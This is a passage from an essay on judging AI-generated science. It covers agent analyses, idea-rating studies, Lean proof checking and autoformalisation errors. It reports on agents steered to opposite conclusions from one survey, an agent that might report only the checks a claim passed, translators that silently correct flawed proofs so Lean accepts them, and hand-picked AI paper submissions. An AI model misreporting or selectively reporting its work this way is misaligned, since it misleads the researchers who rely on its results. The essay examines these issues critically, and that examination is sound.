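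A baseline can also be too easy to beat. The group of genes that CDO1 is supposed to influence is especially active in "basal-like" cell lines, which represent one subtype of breast cancer. If CDO1 is also more active in that subtype, it will correlate with the group. Most random genes don't differ between subtypes, so CDO1 would beat them even if it didn't regulate the group. A harder test would compare CDO1 only with genes that differ between subtypes as much as it does, or look for the correlation within basal-like lines alone. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their baseline treats genes as interchangeable and suggest more refined ones.

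### Trying to break a claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose a *falsification-first* standard, under which anyone who uses an agent to draw a conclusion from existing data would also publish the best attempts to prove it wrong. An agent would look for confounding, biased selection, measurement errors and arbitrary choices that could explain the result. Reviewers would run their own agents on the submitted code with the same aim.

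To show why this is necessary, they told two agents to reach opposite conclusions from an American health survey. Agent A had to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B had to find no relation. Both succeeded:

| | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L of vitamin D | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
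| Agent B | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

Fa and Culjak report Agent B's result per 1 nmol/L. When that result is converted to Agent A's units, the two results conflict much less than the verdicts suggest, since Agent B's interval includes Agent A's estimate. Agent B's analysis was less precise, and it treated the lack of a significant result as evidence of no relation. It was also prompted to ignore the survey's sampling design and adjust for little besides age and sex, which many statisticians would not accept. Both estimates are tiny on a scale from 0 to 27. The experiment still shows that a user can get a publishable-looking argument for either side on request.

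Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip serious attempts at refutation because they took too much time, and that an agent can now make them with almost no effort. This is true of the computing, but someone still has to judge whether the checks were good enough. A claim can pass twenty weak checks, and an agent aiming for a positive result could report only the checks that the claim passed.

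A strict standard also rejects some true claims. If a claim has to pass five independent checks with 80% power each, a true claim passes all five only 33% of the time. Researchers therefore need a rule for combining successes and failures, such as POPPER's, instead of rejecting a claim after a single failure.

Some rival explanations can be tested only with new data. For example, depressed people may spend less time outdoors, which would lower their vitamin D. A survey that measured depression and vitamin D only once cannot distinguish this from an effect of vitamin D on mood, however many agents reanalyse it. A trial that randomly assigns people to take vitamin D or a placebo could, but it would take months and cost far more than the analysis. Fa and Culjak accept this, and would treat an agent's output as a hypothesis, not a publishable conclusion, until someone runs such an experiment.

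### What carrying out an idea adds

Rating ideas on paper takes less work than running experiments. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts' ratings hold up when the ideas are carried out. In their earlier study, experts had rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human researchers and others from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea; 24 ideas came from the agent and 19 from people. Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an AI or a human idea on it. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

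| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Ratings of the AI ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting that would be. Afterwards they could see that the method barely improved on a simple alternative, used too much computing or lacked a proper comparison. In most cases, ratings before the experiments only weakly predicted ratings afterwards.

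The study does not establish that the AI ideas were worse. After the ideas were executed, the differences between AI and human ideas were not significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Most became significant when they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence. The results may also be skewed because 23 of the 66 researchers who started did not finish. Only one stopped because the idea was too vague. The others gave personal reasons, but people may be more likely to drop out for personal reasons when the idea is bad.

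In six of the AI projects, researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. This might have made those ideas look worse, but leaving out the six projects did not change the conclusions.

A language model may be able to predict some of these outcomes without anyone running the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published ideas to predict which idea in each pair had performed better. Using a system that searches earlier papers, the model was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. On 45 pairs about natural language processing, it got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%, no better than guessing. The experts' poor result fits what Si and colleagues found about ratings of ideas on paper.

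The 77% comes from published papers, which tend to report new methods that work. Wen and colleagues checked that the model did not simply favour newer ideas, but a test on unpublished work is more convincing. On 33 pairs in which researchers had compared an unpublished idea with an existing method, accuracy fell to 63.6% (21 pairs). Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. It also matters how often the new ideas won. If they lost 60% of the time, for example, always picking the existing method would score 60%. Such forecasts may help researchers decide which ideas to try first, but they can't yet replace experiments.

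In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents run the experiments as well. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for the model and additional money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. One of the agent-written papers got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

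The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they drew conclusions too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested a few possible warning signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer called this "a huge leap", and it is the same mistake as treating results from four cell lines as a refutation.

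The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches, but AI reviewing tools without that stake raised many of the same objections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues did not give the questions to other human researchers under the same limits, so we don't know how many would have passed. Two failures in two attempts are also compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, by the formula for samples with no successes.

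### Laboratory tests and the number of attempts

Researchers can test ideas about AI on a computer, but testing ideas about biology usually requires a laboratory. According to Si and colleagues, earlier work on systems such as Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes biomedical hypotheses, tested only one or two AI-generated ideas by experiment. One or two tests can support those ideas but provide little evidence of how often the system is right.

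Suppose a system proposes 40 existing drugs as treatments for a type of leukaemia. A specialist picks five, and two of them kill leukaemia cells in a dish. That success rate reflects both the system's proposals and the specialist's choices. To find out what the system contributed, the laboratory could have the specialist also pick five drugs from a list compiled independently of the system, without knowing which list is which.

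The experiment also needs a baseline, for the same reason that Kosmos's genes did. If 20% of all drugs kill these cells at the dose used, there is a 26% chance that at least two of five randomly picked drugs will kill them. Testing the drugs on healthy cells would show whether they kill the diseased cells selectively or are toxic to cells in general.

Finally, someone has to search the literature for earlier reports of the same result. If a paper had already reported that one of the drugs kills these cells, the system might have learned the answer from that paper. The experiment would then still be useful evidence about the drug, but not about whether the system can discover anything.

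Many reports of success leave out the failures. In 2025 a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted a paper generated entirely by an AI system called the AI Scientist. Wen and colleagues report that the system's developers picked three papers by hand from 256 candidates and submitted them, and the workshop accepted one. The success rate of one in three applies only to papers that people had selected. The rate for all 256 is unknown, because the other 253 were never submitted for review.

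Even a genuine success is weak evidence if the number of attempts is unknown. If reviewers accept a worthless paper 10% of the time, a developer who submits three such papers has a 27% chance of at least one acceptance, and one who submits twenty has an 88% chance. Conference reviewing is quite unpredictable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could avoid this problem by announcing in advance how many papers or hypotheses it will submit, how it will choose them and when it will report the results.

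### When nearly everything correlates

A hypothesis can pass a well-run test, with every attempt reported, and still gain little support. In 1967 Paul Meehl pointed out that almost any two measurements in psychology are at least slightly correlated, and a test with enough data will detect the correlation. A theory that predicts only whether a correlation is positive or negative therefore has about a 50% chance of passing, even if it has no merit. Collecting more data makes such a test easier to pass. Meehl contrasted this with physics, where theories often predict a particular number, so better measurements make the test harder.

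Suppose 100 of 1,000 theories are true, and researchers test each one's predicted direction with a very large sample. All 100 true theories pass, but so do about 450 of the 900 false ones, so passing raises the chance that a theory is true from 10% to only 18%. Now suppose each theory makes a riskier prediction, which holds for 80% of true theories and 1% of false ones. Then 80 true theories and nine false ones pass, and passing raises the chance to 90%.

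The random gene sets give a direct measure of Meehl's background correlation. In the prostate data, many random signatures matched the effect of Kosmos's signature, so predicting an effect of that size was not risky. Predicting CDO1's correlation was much riskier, provided that Kosmos did not find the gene by searching the same data.

Independent replication also helps, but repeating the same test rules out only some explanations. If CDO1 correlated with the radiation response by chance, the correlation will probably disappear in new cell lines. If they correlate because both are typical of basal-like cancers, the correlation will reappear in every large enough sample of breast cancer lines, and each replication will seem to support the wrong theory.

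If CDO1 regulates the response, as Kosmos claims, switching it off in basal-like cells before irradiation should weaken the response, while switching off other genes just as typical of those cells generally should not. The subtype explanation does not predict this difference. The prediction would be riskier still if it specified how much weaker the response should be. A second laboratory could then repeat the experiment in cell lines that neither Kosmos nor the first laboratory had used.

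## What a machine-checked proof establishes

Experiments can support the claim that CDO1 regulates the response to radiation, but they cannot rule out an exception in an untested cell line. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. Trying 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 0, 0, 6, 24 and 60, all multiples of 6, but leaves infinitely many numbers untested. A proof by induction covers them all. The claim is true for 0. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 adds 3*n*(*n* + 1), which is always a multiple of 6 because either *n* or *n* + 1 is even. The expression is therefore a multiple of 6 for every *n*.

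A proof assistant checks such arguments mechanically. In Lean, the one that OpenAI and Anthropic have used for their recent results, a user first writes the statement in a formal language:

`theorem six_divides (n : ℕ) : (6 : ℤ) ∣ (n : ℤ)^3 - n`

In words, for any natural number *n* (ℕ), 6 divides *n*³ − *n*, with the subtraction done in the integers (ℤ). The user then supplies a proof, which Lean expands into very small steps. A short program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a few fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

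### What acceptance certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however unreliable the person or AI system that wrote the proof. A mistake in the proof can make Lean's kernel reject a true statement but cannot make it accept a false one. If an AI system submits 10,000 attempted proofs and only ten are valid, the kernel rejects the other 9,990. The check has a specificity of 100%, so its positive predictive value is 100% whatever the base rate and however many attempts failed before one succeeded.

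Lean lets users mark a gap in a proof with the keyword `sorry`. It also lets them add their own axioms, so an author could "prove" a theorem in one line by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which makes this easy to detect. Eigner and colleagues count a result as proved only if the list contains nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms and the code contains no `sorry`.

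The kernel could also have a bug, but other programs can recheck the same proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, and all of them accepted it. The article concludes that the proof could be wrong only if every checker has an unnoticed bug. That assumes the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis. To establish this, people have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the 17 million lines of proof.

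### Errors in translation

*Autoformalisation* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, distinguish two tasks that go by this name. The first is to find any Lean proof of a theorem already stated correctly in Lean. The second is to translate a whole text while preserving the meaning of its definitions, statements and arguments. Success at the first task does not show that the written argument was right.

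GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was given a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof with the correct factors. The theorem is true and Lean accepted the model's proof, but the original written proof is still wrong.

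Systems that revise a translation until Lean accepts it are prone to silently correcting errors in the original proof. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%), so it was less reliable on the steps where students needed to hear about an error. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system corrected it because the Lean code would not otherwise compile.

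OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, contains subtler mismatches between an English paper and its Lean version. The company released both in September 2026, when it announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the corresponding Lean theorem uses *m* + 5.

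The extra derivative makes the Lean bound weaker. Suppose F and its first four derivatives never exceed 1, but its fifth reaches a million. For *m* = 0, the paper's estimate bounds the result by a constant, while the Lean estimate bounds it only by a million times a constant. In a later step, about pressure, the Lean proof differs from the paper in both the bound and the argument for it.

Neither mismatch shows that anything is false. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is right or wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether flows can break down can therefore rely on the Lean version, provided its final statement is right, but it does not support using the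 paper's *m* + 4 estimate in other work.

A mistranslation can also change the statement. Many functions in Lean return a default value where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. Bastounis and colleagues constructed an example using the function for the least element of a set of natural numbers, which returns 0 if the set is empty. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. The textbook then sets *r* = 1/(N + 1) and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. In Lean, N becomes 0 and *r* becomes 1, so Lean accepts the proof even though *r* is undefined in the textbook.

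An AI system can also produce a valid Lean proof of the wrong theorem by misreading a single word, for example by reading "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers".

Developers know about these problems. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs its AI system not to weaken a claim or choose definitions that make the claim trivially true, for example by turning it into a claim about every member of an empty set. If the faithful statement is too hard to prove, the system should leave a gap marked "sorry" rather than prove an unfaithful one.

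Using other AI systems to check the translations has not reliably solved the problem. In 2026 Meta reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta's paper reported that 56% of that book's target statements had been formalised, but the user could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. This is one reader's assessment of one book, though other Lean users also criticised the project.

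### What no algorithm can decide

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on automatic translation, which generalises the example of the missing number. List all polynomials with integer coefficients in *k* + 1 variables, where *k* is at least 9, and call the one at position *e* *p*ₑ. Let *n*ₑ be the smallest natural number *n* for which

*p*ₑ(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₖ. For some polynomials *n*ₑ exists, and for others it doesn't. The theorem is that the set of all *e* for which *n*ₑ exists is "Σ⁰₂-complete". This means that deciding membership is as hard as any problem of the form "is there an *a* such that, for every *b*, a condition that a computer can check is true?"

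So no algorithm can decide correctly, for every *e*, whether *n*ₑ exists. This remains true even if the algorithm can consult an imaginary device that tells whether any given program will eventually stop (the *halting problem*).

The proof relies on encoding computer programs as polynomials. For every program, there is a polynomial whose equation has a solution for a given *n* exactly when the program stops on input *n*. For that polynomial, *n*ₑ exists exactly when some input makes the program run forever. The imaginary device could test the inputs one at a time, but if the program stops on all of them, the search would never end.

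A second theorem extends this to definitions with longer alternations of "there is" and "for every", whose difficulty increases without limit as the alternations lengthen. Bastounis and colleagues summarise the two results by calling faithful autoformalisation "harder than any computational problem". This description applies to a translator that must handle every such definition, either by translating it faithfully or by correctly reporting that no faithful translation is possible.

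The theorems do not rule out checking a particular translation. Anyone can see that *x* + *y* = *n* always has a solution, and anyone who knows the notation can see that *m* + 5 differs from *m* + 4. The theorems also do not imply anything about how often AI systems mistranslate the definitions that mathematicians actually write. A translator can also avoid the limit by declining to answer. A translator that must prove in Lean that a number exists before using it will never use a number that doesn't exist, but it will sometimes fail to translate a legitimate definition.

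Eigner and colleagues cite the limit as a reason to keep people involved. This is a weak reason, because the theorems give no reason to think that people can decide all the cases that algorithms cannot. Eigner and colleagues also give a better reason, which is that some sentences are ambiguous and only their author knows the intended meaning.

### A procedure for checking translations

Eigner and colleagues turn these concerns into a procedure:

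1. A person states the claims, and the software freezes their exact wording before it runs any tool.
2. Fixed rules settle minor ambiguities. If a sentence could be true on one reading and false on another, the software tests both readings as separate claims.
3. An AI system writes a version of each claim for several tools, working from the frozen wording each time. It may not translate one tool's code into another's, which would copy any misreading.
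4. It then translates each version literally back into English and compares the result with the claim.
5. An auditor, which may be another AI system, looks for mismatches using only the frozen wording, the source text and the final code. In a *perturbation test*, the auditor changes one assumption or number and runs the check again. If the check still passes when the change should matter, it never used that item.
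6. A person decides what to do about each mismatch, such as trying again, accepting it with a label or amending the claim.

A literal back-translation would probably reveal that "odd" had become "prime". A perturbation test would help with the missing number, because Lean would accept the equation for *r* whatever polynomial the auditor put into the definition. Neither safeguard is certain to work, because the back-translation can be wrong and the auditor may miss the same errors as the translator.

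On 21 October 2026, Eigner and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 run the first part of the procedure on two claims. One was that 6 divides *n*³ − *n* for every natural number *n*. The other was that the largest value of *x*e⁻ˣ for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The software noted that people disagree about whether 0 is a natural number, but this makes no difference to the first claim. In the second, "0.37" could be an exact value or a rounded one, so the software tested both readings. It used Lean and two mathematical packages, Wolfram Language and MATLAB:

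| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides *n*³ − *n* | Proved | Proved, apart from one step | Proved |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum is 0.37 after rounding | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if the author meant 0.37 exactly and true if the author was rounding. MATLAB found this value but could not prove it was the maximum. For the first claim, MATLAB checked the six possible remainders after dividing *n* by 6. The argument that these cover every number appeared only in a code comment, which the back-translation flagged. The three tools took 91 seconds in total.

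The example explains the method well but does not measure its reliability. Even a random sample of two claims would be far too small to estimate an error rate. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit, so the example includes no perturbation tests, and nobody had to choose between the two readings. The same AI system wrote the code for all three tools and could have misread a claim the same way each time. Eigner and colleagues suggest testing the method on claims whose correct verdicts are fixed in advance.

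### OpenAI's October 2026 release

Checking every translation by hand is hard when results arrive in bulk. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later, which would explain why Eigner and colleagues, citing the repository, count 719. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean versions, and a family can also include companion arguments and alternative proofs, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes. A Lean proof of the main result therefore doesn't necessarily cover every manuscript in its family.

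A sign error led to the three withdrawals by invalidating an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an internal OpenAI audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

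The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about proofs without Lean versions. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The number of failures is irrelevant to a result with a faithful Lean proof, but it matters for the others because a model that writes thousands of plausible proofs will produce some whose errors are hard to spot.

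Independent confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof. The release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that this proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently nobody yet understood it. Lean can establish that a theorem is true without giving mathematicians the ideas they hope to learn from its proof.

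Experts can check a formal statement without fully understanding its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Lean version of the problem with the original and were satisfied that they matched. The physicists said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Their check took expertise, because a formal statement that a physical theory exists is far harder to read than one about divisibility by 6.

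### Why empirical claims are different

Lean cannot certify a claim about breast cancer cells, such as the one about CDO1, unless someone adds axioms that describe the cells. For example, a biologist could write equations in which CDO1 activates other genes, and then prove in Lean that switching CDO1 off weakens the response. The proof would establish that this result follows from the equations, but only experiments could show whether the equations describe real cells.

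Proofs can still help with parts of an empirical argument. Lean can check that a correlation was calculated correctly from a given table, or check the mathematics behind a statistical procedure such as LORD, but it cannot check that the laboratory labelled the samples correctly. It could verify that a prescribed dose is below a stated limit, but not that the patient has the disease the drug is for.

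Physicists trusted Yang–Mills theory long before OpenAI's proof because its predictions agree closely with measurements. The proof concerns whether the theory makes mathematical sense, and it would be just as valid if real particles behaved differently.
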